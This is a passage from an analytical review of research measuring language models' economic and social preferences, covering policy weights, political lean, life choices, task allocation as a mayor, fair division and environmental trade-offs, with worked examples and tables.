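The paper's most surprising finding, that growth matters least, depends heavily on how much each indicator varied in the prompts. Growth varied by 1.5 percentage points, inflation by 3 points and the Gini coefficient by 4 points. Dividing each effect by the size of the change gives a fairer comparison, if the effects are linear. A one-point change then moves the score by 2.0 points for growth, 2.4 for inflation, 3.6 for the Gini coefficient and at most 0.3 for public debt. By this measure, growth has a weight close to inflation's and well above debt's, whereas debt had three times as much weight as growth in the original results.

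Different ranges could also have reversed the order of growth and inequality. Suppose growth had ranged from 1 point below the IMF's forecast to 2 points above it, and the Gini coefficient from half a point down to half a point up. With the same effect per point of each indicator, the total effect of growth would be 5.9 points and that of inequality 3.6. The paper would then have reported that GPT-4o mini gives more weight to growth than to inequality, even though the model was the same. The narrower range is arguably more realistic for inequality, since Gini coefficients usually move slowly and a gap of 4 points after two years is large.

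GPT-4o mini weighted inequality heavily even per unit. In its evaluations, a rise of one Gini point cancelled out about 1.8 percentage points of extra growth.

Such a calculation isn't possible for environmental harm and financial risk, because the prompts gave only the direction of change, not its size. A model may interpret "emissions increase" as a small rise or a very large one. The 14.5 points for environmental harm therefore measure the effect of a phrase and cannot be converted into a price per tonne of carbon dioxide.

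Both growth levels were above the forecast, one by a little and the other by a lot, whereas inequality and pollution could get better or worse. People often show loss aversion, meaning a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size. If models do too, a policy that reduced growth would lose more than 2.0 points for each percentage point of growth lost, and the experiment could not have detected this.

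Chupilkin revised the paper in December 2025, and the abstract of the new version does report loss aversion. It also reverses the result for growth, with most models now showing a strong preference for high growth, low unemployment and low inequality over low inflation and low public debt. This fits the suspicion that growth ranked last in the July version because of the levels in the prompts, though other changes between the two versions could also be responsible. Either way, the paper no longer supports the claim that language models give growth little weight.

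A small effect for growth also need not mean indifference, because the regression measures what growth adds while the other six outcomes stay the same. Much of the usual case for growth is that it creates jobs and makes public debt easier to manage, but the prompts already stated what would happen to jobs and debt. Someone who valued growth only for those consequences would give it no extra weight here, yet would still support most policies that raise it. An experiment could test this by leaving unemployment and debt out of the projections. If the effect of growth then rose sharply, the model was probably treating growth as a sign of the missing outcomes.

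### Whether the weights are left-leaning

The paper's title calls the models left-leaning, and the July version describes their evaluations as what "some may call a left of center orientation". The models' strong responses to inequality and pollution support this description, as does their greater response to unemployment than to inflation, a priority that political economists have often associated with left-wing parties. Financial stability, which had nearly as much weight as inequality, is harder to place politically because central bankers and investors of all political persuasions care about it.

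The experiment had no human respondents, so it cannot show how the models' weights compare with people's. Most people presumably prefer less unemployment, less pollution and fewer bank failures. A conservative voter given the same vignettes might also have reacted more strongly to a four-point difference in the Gini coefficient than to a choice between good growth and very good growth. To justify calling the models left-wing, researchers would need to give the vignettes to people across the political spectrum and check whether the models' weights are closest to those of left-wing respondents. They should compare shares rather than raw effects, because people also differ in how much of a rating scale they use.

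One comparison in Chupilkin's data is mild evidence against a general preference for left-wing economic policy in GPT-4o mini. All five proposals came with the same 128 sets of outcomes, so differences between their average scores reflect how the model responded to the proposals themselves. Trade liberalisation had the highest average, 64.5, while the fiscal stimulus averaged 61.1. However, the gap is small, and the model's role differed between the two prompts.

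Other studies have tested models' political opinions more directly or compared models with people. In *Unveiling Biases in AI*, Becchetti and Solferino (2025) put questions from the European Social Survey to ChatGPT, and Chupilkin cites them as finding a substantial left-wing bias. Their human data show why the reference group matters. On an 11-point scale, 44% of respondents gave the maximum score to the government's responsibility for health care, but only 32% placed themselves to the left of centre. A chatbot that also gave the maximum score would be giving the most common answer in the survey, but would sound left-wing to many Americans.

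*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews this literature and reports that most leading models lean left on polarised topics, some mildly and others strongly. It cites *Only a Little to the Left*, by Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), as evidence that the lean remains after allowing for question wording, a recurrent worry about such findings. The review acknowledges that individual studies have shortcomings and bases its conclusion largely on how many of them agree.

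According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceive some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt makes many models more neutral. Their findings concern the wording and argument of written answers, whereas Chupilkin's models returned only a number. A model could write even-handed prose about a tax reform and still weigh inequality heavily in its score, or the reverse.

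The political preferences that a user reveals can also affect a model's answers far more than any default. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models for voting advice during Japan's 2026 lower house election, using 36,300 invented voter profiles. Changing a voter's policy stances moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 7 points for demographic characteristics. Matching a voter to a party is easier than evaluating a policy, because the voter has already supplied the values. The ministers in Chupilkin's experiment had no stated ideology, so it measured the models' defaults.

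There is thus fairly broad evidence that language models' political opinions tend to lean left, and Chupilkin's weights are compatible with it. But without a human sample for comparison, the weights add little to that evidence and don't show how much to correct for the supposed bias.

### GPT-5.4 and Americans choosing between lives

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compares people with a language model on personal rather than political choices. People and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read the same pairs of life stories and said which life they would prefer for themselves. A research assistant had drafted 28 stories by November 2022, each covering a fictional person's work, family, hobbies and death in a few paragraphs. The researchers then varied the age at death between 60 and 90 and set household income up to a third above or below a typical figure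 for the occupation. They also added a sentence about hardship at work or good health to some stories.

The human sample contained 2,907 people who made 29,748 choices, and it was weighted to resemble the adult population of the United States. GPT-5.4 was given the same choices and told to answer as an adult American. In one version it was told to reply immediately with a letter, and in the other it could reason first. The researchers collected its answers before publishing any of the human results, so GPT-5.4 could not have learned those results in training.

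Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same life 61% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between GPT-5.4's choice and a person's was 0.33 without reasoning and 0.36 with it. GPT-5.4's choice therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's did.

This does not mean that GPT-5.4 understands people better than they understand each other. Human answers are noisy. When Abdel Haq and colleagues showed people one pair again about four weeks later, the two answers had a correlation of 0.49. If people answer according to their real preference most of the time and at random otherwise, 30% of their answers are random (1 − √0.49). The same calculation gives 9% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning. People also disagree with one another, and the researchers estimated that, noise aside, an average of 20% prefer the less popular life in a pair.

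These figures limit how well any model could do. If GPT-5.4 always identified the majority's preference, 80% of people would agree with it and 20% would disagree, for a correlation of 0.6. Randomness in people's answers multiplies this by 0.70, and randomness in the model's answers multiplies it by 0.91, which leaves 0.38. The actual correlation, 0.33, is about 86% of that. The researchers interpret this percentage as the share of pairs in which GPT-5.4 correctly infers what most people prefer, and it rises to 92% with reasoning. They assume that GPT-5.4 guesses at random on the remaining pairs and so still picks the majority's choice in half of them. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

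Recovering weights is harder than predicting choices, but more important for policy evaluation. The researchers ran a regression much like Chupilkin's and divided the effect of each attribute by the effect of income. The resulting ratio measures how much income an attribute, such as a longer life, is worth. Random answers weaken all the effects in the same proportion, which leaves the ratio unchanged, so people whose answers are noisy can be compared with a consistent model. The table gives the results for several OpenAI models.

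| | Correlation with human choices | Value of a longer life, compared with humans | Value of avoiding hardship at work, compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.33 | +44% | −32% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 0.36 | +126% | +75% |
| GPT-4.1, no reasoning | 0.33 | −31% | −31% |
| GPT-4o, no reasoning | 0.28 | −5% | +20% |
| GPT-4o mini, no reasoning | 0.26 | −72% | +34% |

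Abdel Haq and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 without reasoning gives valuations close to the human ones, because neither difference is statistically significant. That reading is generous, since the margin of error for longevity runs from roughly the human value to almost twice that. Human responses to good health and era of birth were too noisy for a useful comparison.

The results with reasoning give more cause to doubt that a model has good judgement because it agrees with people. Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting which life people would choose, but it also raised the model's valuation of longevity to more than twice the human one. The researchers suggest that reasoning directs attention to the most striking features of a story, which helps with the prediction but not with trading off income against years of life. Chupilkin's models had to answer immediately with a number. Their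 estimated weights might have been different if they had reasoned first, as most leading models now do by default on difficult questions.

GPT-4o mini, which produced most of Chupilkin's data, had the lowest correlation in this table. It also valued a longer life 72% less than people did, relative to personal income, even though it had given national growth a small weight in the policy experiment. The two findings are compatible, since a person may want a high income and also want the government to put equality before growth. But they make it hard to conclude that GPT-4o mini gives money a low weight in general.

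The life stories also contained friendships, volunteering and involvement in a community, which come closer to social cohesion than anything in Chupilkin's prompts. When the researchers estimated the value of each of the 28 stories apart from the details they had varied, people and GPT-5.4 largely agreed. The values estimated for people explained 84% of the variation in those estimated for GPT-5.4 without reasoning, and 58% with reasoning. But 28 stories are too few to separate the value of community from that of marriage, an interesting career or a peaceful death.

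Models playing conservative and progressive voters may be a poor substitute for the human sample that Chupilkin lacked. Abdel Haq and colleagues told GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in a further test also their attitudes to money, work, risk and helping others. Neither addition made the model meaningfully better at recovering people's preferences. A model may predict what the typical American would choose and still be poor at predicting how individual Americans differ, so a test of whether its policy weights are left-leaning would need real voters.

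## Total output against equality

A social welfare function is a formula that combines the incomes or well-being of everyone in a society into one score. It determines how much total income is worth giving up for a more equal distribution. Chupilkin's vignettes gave only the change in the Gini coefficient, not who gained or lost, so they could not show which function a model's judgements resemble.

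### Four welfare functions

In an invented society of three people, the government can set low, medium or high taxes. Higher taxes raise the lowest income but reduce the total. Incomes are in thousands of dollars.

| | Incomes | Gini | Mean | Geometric mean | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low tax | 10, 30, 110 | 0.44 | 50 | 32.1 | 10 |
| Medium tax | 16, 40, 70 | 0.29 | 42 | 35.5 | 16 |
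| High tax | 25, 30, 35 | 0.07 | 30 | 29.7 | 25 |

The last three columns correspond to three standard functions, which Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, set out for researchers who build prediction systems:

Utilitarian: W = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

Nash: W = (y₁ × y₂ × … × yₙ)^(1/n)

Maximin: W = min(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the individual incomes. The utilitarian function favours low taxes, the Nash function medium taxes, and maximin high taxes. Maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice and depends only on the worst-off person's income.

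Economists often use a family of functions that contains all three:

W = [(y₁^(1−ε) + … + yₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε))

The parameter ε measures aversion to inequality. At ε = 0 the formula gives the mean income, as ε approaches 1 it gives the geometric mean, and as ε grows without limit it approaches the lowest income. If one person has half the income of another, an extra dollar for the poorer person counts twice as much at ε = 1 and four times as much at ε = 2. In the example, low taxes score highest when ε is below about 0.66, medium taxes when it is between about 0.66 and about 2, and high taxes when it is above that. W is the income that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. At ε = 2, low taxes are only as good as giving everyone $21,000, although the average income is $50,000.

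The example treats income as well-being. A utilitarian who thinks that a dollar matters less to the rich might add up the logarithms of incomes, which gives the same ranking as the Nash function. Maximising total output is therefore utilitarian only if each unit brings the same benefit to whoever receives it.

### Twenty models as mayor

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had models create a distribution instead of judging one. Each model played the mayor of a small town and assigned 50 tasks, one at a time, to 12 members, which were smaller language models. The tasks were maths problems and factual questions that required several pieces of evidence. Members earned a commission for each assignment, whether or not they answered correctly. If a member failed, the mayor could give the task to another member, so a run lasted about 100 rounds.

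The researchers built 63 task sequences in which the same members tended to do best throughout. The mayor could raise output by relying on them, or spread the work and accept a lower return. In the prompt, they told the mayor to allocate the work "fairly and efficiently" and included a table of each member's results on standard AI tests. After every round, the mayor received each member's track record, the overall return on investment and the Gini coefficient.

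The return is the number of tasks solved divided by the computing cost of the members' answers. The overall score is

Score = (1 − Gini) × return

where the Gini coefficient measures how unequally the mayor distributed the tasks. Applied to the three tax policies, with mean income in place of the return, the formula gives 27.8, 30.0 and 27.8, so it favours medium taxes.

Shi and colleagues tested 20 models, all released in 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Zhipu. For comparison, they also ran simple rules, including one that gave each task to the member with the fewest so far and another that always picked from the few members with the highest returns so far. The last column below is the correlation between the tasks members received and their initial test results.

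| | Gini | Return | Score | Correlation with test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest-tasks rule | 0.04 | 38.9 | 36.5 | |
| Random assignment | 0.18 | 33.8 | 27.6 | |
| Highest-return rule | 0.75 | 122.2 | 31.2 | |
| Average of the 20 models | 0.50 | 53.8 | 24.8 | 0.70 |
| Kimi K2 (most equal) | 0.36 | 47.6 | 28.5 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4 | 0.38 | 34.9 | 22.2 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (highest score) | 0.41 | 53.9 | 30.1 | 0.56 |
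| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 58.7 | 26.8 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.51 | 68.9 | 28.0 | 0.64 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (highest return) | 0.55 | 69.5 | 28.1 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 High (least equal) | 0.59 | 44.3 | 18.0 | 0.80 |

If six of 12 members share all the work equally and the other six get none, the Gini is 0.5. The models' actual distributions were less clear-cut, but the average one was roughly that concentrated. The highest-return rule is as unequal as dividing everything among three members.

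Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation and put productivity first, which leads to severe inequality. The models did concentrate the work but gained surprisingly little from it. Their average return was 38% higher than that of the fewest-tasks rule, while the highest-return rule, which used the same track records the models saw, more than tripled it. Both rules outscored all 20 models, and even random assignment outscored 15 of them. GPT-5 High created the most inequality, yet its return was only 14% above the fewest-tasks rule's. Grok 4 produced more inequality and a lower return than that rule.

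A mayor who cared only about output would not have behaved like this. Part of the explanation is what the researchers call profile bias. Models such as GPT-5 High and Grok 4 kept giving tasks to members with impressive test results, even when others had been more productive. Some of the inequality therefore came from poor estimates of who would do well, rather than from a high weight on output.

The allocations also changed with the instructions. When Shi and colleagues told nine of the models to explain each choice in one short sentence, inequality rose for eight of them. They describe this as models becoming more utilitarian when they think less, but the return rose for only five of the nine. Hunyuan-TurboS's Gini rose from 0.55 to 0.74 while its return fell from 69 to 47, which looks more like repeatedly choosing the same few recipients than preferring higher output.

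In another test, the researchers added a sentence or two of persuasion to the prompt for ten models. A threat of dismissal for unfairness and a promise that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position each lowered the Gini by 0.08 on average and reduced the return by 6 to 7 points. Appeals to justice and to the team's shared values lowered the Gini by only 0.02 to 0.03. Shi and colleagues infer that models respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. However, the models may simply have followed an instruction, because the threat and the promise both began with "You must be fair" and the moral appeals contained no such order.

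### Judging one's own share

Unlike a mayor deciding for others, the models in *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) judged a share that they themselves received. The paper reused an experiment in which 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada, imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. Each model answered the same ten questions in the same order as each person, so it gave 1,500 answers.

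In one question, the pirate values the whole treasure at $241 and receives a jacket and a rum barrel worth $58. This division fails two common tests of fairness. It is not proportional, because a quarter of the treasure would be worth about $60, and it is not envy-free, because the pirate values another pirate's bundle at $93. When items cannot be split, there may be no division that passes these tests, so researchers also study weaker ones. For example, a division is envy-free up to one good if removing a single item from the other person's bundle would eliminate any envy.

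People and models both accepted envy-free divisions most often. When a division passed only a weaker test, people accepted it about half the time, most models did so much less often, and the advanced reasoning models almost never did. The models' answers matched the corresponding person's in 55% to 67% of cases. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, matched most often. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most recent model tested, matched in 61% of cases.

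The answers depended heavily on what participants saw and what the researchers asked. The table shows how often participants judged the division fair. Keeping one's own bundle in the swap question counted as judging it fair.

| | Only own bundle visible | All bundles visible | "Do you find your share acceptable?" | Keep or swap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 36% | 69% | 63% | 26% |
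| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% | 25% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 19% | 28% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33% | 19% | 30% | 26% |

The three advanced reasoning models approved less often when they saw the other bundles, because these revealed shares they would have preferred. Seeing the other bundles hardly affected people. Replacing "acceptable" with "fair" also lowered the models' approval rates, though less for the advanced ones.

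Han and colleagues used another model to classify the written reasoning of three models. When a model could see only its own bundle, its reasoning was mostly about whether the bundle was worth a quarter of the total. When the question included an offer to swap and the division was not envy-free, 65% to 97% of the reasoning was about the model's own gain. They conclude that the question largely determines which standard of fairness a model applies, except when the division is envy-free.

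The models' swaps were more self-interested than people's. When a swap would benefit both sides, every model took it more than 80% of the time, while people took it less than half the time. A substantial share of people made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most of the models never did. Telling the models to be generous did not consistently change their judgements. The models' strictness therefore seems to be about their own position at least as much as equality in general, and it would be a mistake to read it as a high weight on a country's Gini coefficient.

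The researchers also trained two models on the human answers by adjusting a small set of added parameters. Phi-4 improved on the acceptability questions, but only by learning to give the most common human answer regardless of the division. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on the swap questions fell by more than 40%. Han and colleagues attribute the poor results to the small amount of human data and do not rule out such training.

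### Why a model might penalise inequality and still create it

In Chupilkin's experiment, GPT-4o mini scored a policy 14.3 points lower when the Gini coefficient was higher, yet the models acting as mayor produced Ginis of about 0.5. Differences between the models tested may explain part of this discrepancy, but probably not all of it, because GPT-4o was in both experiments, though possibly in different versions. It also gave a lower score to a stimulus that raised inequality, but as mayor it reached a Gini of 0.51.

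Perhaps models react to inequality when a question states it as an outcome, but overlook it when it builds up from many small decisions. The mayor saw the Gini after every round, so a lack of labelling cannot be the whole explanation. Each decision, however, changed the figure very little. If the 12 members have four tasks each, giving one of them a fifth task raises the Gini from 0 to only 0.02. A model that weighs one assignment at a time could prefer the stronger member every time and end up with a distribution it would have rejected at the start.

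Hosseini and Khanna (2025) ran the closest test of this idea in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*. They asked the same models both to construct the fairest division of some goods and to pick it from a menu. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the division with the smallest gap between people when given the menu, but none of the four models tested constructed it often. In one example, the first person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. Giving the third good to the first person, the first good to the second person and the second good to nobody leaves each with a value of 35. The largest total comes from giving the first person the first and third goods, worth 80 to them, and the second person the second good, worth 40 to them.

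The contrast may reflect how hard it is to search through the possible divisions, which a menu makes unnecessary. Even this small problem has 27 divisions, counting those that leave goods unassigned, and a problem with three people and six goods has 4,096. The difficulty of searching cannot explain the mayors' behaviour, because equalising tasks only requires picking whoever has had the fewest. The equal division is also a questionable ideal in this example, because another division gives the two people 45 and 65, which leaves both better off.

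Hosseini and Khanna also report that models maximise total welfare unless the prompt explicitly asks for fairness. The mayor's prompt asked for both fairness and efficiency, and the models' allocations fell between the two extremes.

Models may also apply different standards when they advise and when they allocate. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models on cases where two patients need the same kidney and one of them has, for example, drunk heavily. On a five-point scale, the models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models mostly chose at random.

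A model's judgement may therefore have little influence on how it allocates. But in this case allocating made the models treat people more equally, the opposite of what happened in the town, so the change of role does not by itself predict more inequality. The models' answers described allocating by behaviour as unfair. That is consistent with blaming people for their behaviour, because someone can blame a patient for drinking and still think it unfair to withhold a kidney for it.

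The stakes also differ between tasks. A pirate loses nothing by calling a share unacceptable. In the ultimatum game, a player who rejects an offer leaves both sides with nothing, and *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Gemma model accepted any positive offer, whereas Gemma 3 had called only 4% of shares acceptable when it could see just its own bundle. But in the punishment games of *Outraged AI* (2025), four models punished a 16–14 split about as readily as a 20–10 split, and the cost of punishing deterred them less than it deterred people. Results from one game are therefore a poor guide to another, and in some other games models give almost no weight to inequality.

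The recipients in the town may not have seemed to be in need, or even human. Their scores appeared in the table of test results as measures of "the model's ability", so a mayor could infer that the recipients were computer programs. Giving a program fewer maths problems deprives nobody of income. Shi and colleagues did not test human mayors, who might also have given most of the work to the recipients who were best at it.

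The two experiments also showed very different trade-offs between output and equality. In Chupilkin's stimulus vignettes, GPT-4o treated one extra point of growth as making up for about one extra Gini point. As mayor, it ended up 47 Gini points above the fewest-tasks rule, with a return 51% higher. If 1% more return is worth as much as one point of growth, the gain roughly offsets the inequality, and GPT-4o's choices in the two experiments were consistent. The rate was estimated over four Gini points, far too narrow a range to apply reliably to 47, but the comparison shows that a model can treat inequality as bad and still accept a lot of it when the gain is large. The same reasoning doesn't explain the result for GPT-5 High, which got 14% more return for 54 Gini points.

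The size of the gain and the nature of the recipients together seem to matter at least as much as whether the inequality is labelled. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing each model the final return and Gini of its own allocation beside those of the fewest-tasks rule, and asking it to choose between them. If a model chose the more equal result, the inequality in its own allocation would have been unintended. Repeating the test with named people who need the income would show whether the recipients affect the choice.

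### People choosing between equal and unequal societies

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) gave 300 people in the UK a choice closer to Chupilkin's. Participants imagined being policymakers choosing between a policy that would give everyone the same quality of life and one that would make some people better off and others worse off. The researchers described the possible lives in terms of work, relationships and fitness, and told participants that the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose. They then lowered the share of people who would be worse off step by step until the participant accepted the unequal policy.

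In choices that did not involve death, the typical participant accepted the unequal policy if one person in ten would lose, but refused it if one in five would. In gambles with their own lives, they accepted a one-in-five chance of losing but refused even odds. Overall, 87% of participants were averse to inequality in society, and 73% were more averse to it than to personal risk.

Cooper and colleagues used these answers to calculate how much average life satisfaction people would give up for equality. The UK average was 7.45 out of 10. The median participant's valuations imply that the actual distribution was only as good as everyone having 5.69, which means giving up about 1.8 points. Averaging the participants' valuations instead gives 0.9 points. Both figures depend on choices with very small probabilities, which people tend to overweight. A standard correction for this reduces the estimate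 to between 0.3 and 0.7 points, depending on the method.

Participants' aversion to inequality was not significantly related to their political views. This weakens the case for calling a model left-wing because it penalises inequality, although political views may still affect how people judge income inequality, even if they don't affect how people judge inequality in life satisfaction. The experiment cannot provide a human benchmark for the models' weights, because participants compared distributions of life satisfaction rather than Gini coefficients and could end up among the worse off. They also chose between finished distributions, and might have created more inequality than they wanted if they had handed out jobs one at a time.

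## Money against the environment

A price for carbon dioxide is the amount of money worth giving up to prevent a tonne of emissions. A regulation that costs €1 billion and prevents 5 million tonnes of emissions costs €200 a tonne, so it is worth adopting if the price is €300 a tonne but not if it is €100. Chupilkin's vignettes gave no amounts for emissions, so they could not reveal such a price.

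### Carbon prices and green budgets

Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, asked 31 models how many euros a tonne of CO₂ emissions should cost. Most answers were between €50 and €200. Eleven models answered about €100 or less, not far from the 2025 average of €73 for emission permits at EU auctions. The German Environment Agency, where two of the researchers work, estimates that a tonne causes €300 of climate damage.

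The researchers also asked what the same tonne costs society, and most models gave an equal or higher figure. Economists often recommend a carbon price equal to the damage, and a model that applied this rule would have given the same number for both questions. Kunkel and colleagues suggest that the word "should" brings in other considerations, such as trade-offs for society. If so, the gap between the two answers reflects some weight on the costs of climate policy.

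On attitude questions from a German national survey, 19 of the 31 models scored above the average German on both emotional concern and beliefs about the environment, and four scored below on both. Two of the items are about trade-offs between money and the environment. Agreeing with one means supporting more economic growth even if it harms the environment, and agreeing with the other means supporting a lower standard of living for the environment's sake. The researchers average these items with eight others, so a high score does not show how a model answered those two.

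The models' answers about money correlated only weakly with their attitudes. Kunkel and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these answers, because the same model's valuation of ecosystems could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question mentioned billions or trillions.

In *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future*, Bush, Aksoy and colleagues (2025) had five older models act as a decision-maker in an organisation and divide one million between a greener supply chain and the use of AI in advertising. Each model did this 100 times. All five gave the supply chain more than half on average, from 541,000 for DeepSeek V3 to 727,500 for Llama 3.3. They could have done so because they rated AI advertising poorly, so the result is weak evidence of how models weigh money against the environment in general.

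The models' opinions were a poor guide to their spending. When asked whether sustainability or the spread of AI matters more, DeepSeek favoured sustainability most, but it gave the supply chain the least money. Llama favoured sustainability second least, but it gave the supply chain the most. This pattern may be due to chance, because the ratings were close together and there were only five models.

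### Three weights in one utility function

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated the weights on money, equality and the environment together. Their models played short games for tokens with a partner, and a single choice could affect the model's own earnings, the partner's earnings and the environment. The researchers assume that a player values the result as

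U = (wₘ[(1 − a)X + aY] − wₛ|X − Y| + wₑE) / 10

where X is the player's own total earnings, Y is the partner's, and E is the environmental outcome. Dividing by ten, the number of tokens a player receives each round, only sets the scale.

The material weight, wₘ, measures how much earnings matter. Altruism, a, is the share of that weight given to the partner's earnings. At 0 the player values only its own earnings, at 0.5 both players' equally, and at 1 only the partner's. The inequality weight, wₛ, applies to the gap between the two players' earnings, and is positive for a player that dislikes the gap and negative for one that likes it. The environmental weight is wₑ, and the three weights sum to 1, ignoring the sign of wₛ.

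Dividing wₑ by wₘ gives the number of tokens that one environmental unit is worth to the player. For example, with weights of 0.2 on the environment and 0.8 on money, the player would give up a quarter of a token for one unit. Abels and colleagues choose the size of the unit, and in the standard case they scale it so that the environmental outcome can vary as widely as the players' earnings. The unit does not represent a tonne of carbon or of any other substance, so these weights cannot be converted into a carbon price either.

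### One round of the public goods game

In the public goods game, each player has ten tokens and decides how many to contribute. Suppose each contributed token gives 0.6 tokens back to the contributor and 0.8 to the other player, and improves the environment by 0.6 units. Suppose the other player always contributes five tokens, and the model has this information. If the model contributes x tokens, it earns 10 − x + 0.6x + 0.8 × 5, or 14 − 0.4x. The last three columns show the utility of each result to three players.

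| Contribution | Own earnings | Partner's earnings | Environment | Values only own earnings | Values both players' earnings equally | Values own earnings and environment equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 8 | 3 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.95 |

The first player keeps everything and the other two contribute everything. A player that cares about its own earnings and the environment should contribute if its environmental weight is above 0.4, because each token it contributes lowers its earnings by 0.4 and adds 0.6 environmental units. A player that cares only about avoiding a gap should contribute five tokens.

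A contribution of ten could therefore come from concern for the partner or for the environment. To tell these apart, Abels and colleagues reversed the environmental effect in some scenarios, so that contributions cause harm. In those scenarios, a player that values both players' earnings equally should contribute if its environmental weight is below 0.25 and keep its tokens otherwise. They drew 500 scenarios for each game, varying the returns, the environmental stakes, the partner's behaviour and the players' initial earnings.

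### Separating mistakes from preferences

Choices also contain mistakes, and an analyst who ignores them will misjudge the weights. The mayors in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, for instance, created some of their inequality by misjudging which members would do well. Abels and colleagues therefore combine the utility function with a description of how players depart from it, and call the result the Preference-Behavior Model. The probability of choosing an action is

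P = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P(long) + ωP(short)] + ε/11

P(long) is the probability of the action when the player considers all remaining rounds, and P(short) is the probability when it considers only the current round. The parameter ω is the share of decisions based on the current round alone. The lapse rate, ε, is the share of choices made at random among the eleven possible contributions, from 0 to 10.

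Three further parameters determine P(long) and P(short). Precision measures how reliably the player picks the better option when the difference in utility is small. Discounting reduces the value of later rounds in long planning. Repetition is a tendency to choose or avoid the previous action.

Imprecision alone can substantially change how much a player contributes. In the example above, the player that values its own earnings and the environment equally gains only 0.10 in utility by contributing ten tokens instead of none. With a precision of 20, it contributes about 6.9 on average. An analyst who assumed that players make no mistakes would have trouble explaining intermediate contributions without a dislike of gaps, which this player doesn't have. The purely self-interested player has more at stake, 0.40, and contributes about 0.8 with the same precision.

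Failing to plan ahead causes a similar problem in games with several rounds. A player that exhausts a shared resource for this reason may seem to give the environment no weight.

Abels and colleagues estimate the weights and error parameters together. For each combination, they calculate how probable the observed choices would be, and they give more credence to combinations that make those choices likely. They start by assuming that players mostly plan ahead and make few mistakes. Different combinations can still explain the same choices, and they acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to separate preferences from errors in a unique way.

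### Three games and fifteen elicitation tasks

The three models were Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. All are small enough for the researchers to run on their own machines, and larger models may behave differently. Each played up to five rounds of a game against a scripted partner whose rule was stated in the prompt.

Besides the public goods game, they played the collective-risk dilemma, which Milinski and colleagues introduced in a 2008 experiment on preventing dangerous climate change. If the players' joint contribution falls short of a threshold, both may lose some or all of the tokens they kept, and the environment suffers too. In the common-pool resource dilemma, the players draw on a shared stock that can regrow but collapses if they take too much.

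The models also completed fifteen elicitation tasks, ten established and five new. These are one-off choices about dividing tokens between the model and either a passive recipient or an environmental cause. In one price list, the model chooses repeatedly between a varying number of tokens for itself and ten tokens for an environmental organisation. If it gives up eight tokens to send the organisation ten, its environmental weight must be more than 0.8 times its material weight, assuming it made no mistake. In other tasks, the tokens go towards retiring EU emission permits instead of funding an organisation.

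### Greener in the tasks than in the games

Without any instruction about what to value, all three models gave roughly equal weight to their own and the recipient's earnings in the elicitation tasks, and a high weight to the environment. In the games, altruism was close to zero for every model, and environmental weights were much lower than in the tasks. The environmental weights were near zero for all three models in the resource dilemma, and for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where Gemma's was somewhat higher. All three models gave the environment more weight in the collective-risk dilemma than in the resource dilemma, but still less than in the tasks.

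Poor planning does not explain the difference. Abels and colleagues used the weights from the tasks to predict choices in the last round of each game, when there is no future to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they left the partner with little. Environmental outcomes were often, but not always, worse than predicted.

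The comparison between the tasks and the games is less reliable for the environment than for altruism, because the environmental units differ. A unit in the tasks is a token that goes to an environmental organisation or towards retiring permits, while a unit in the games is an abstract quantity. A model could value the first more than the second without being inconsistent. The partner's earnings are tokens in both settings, so a difference in units cannot explain why altruism disappeared.

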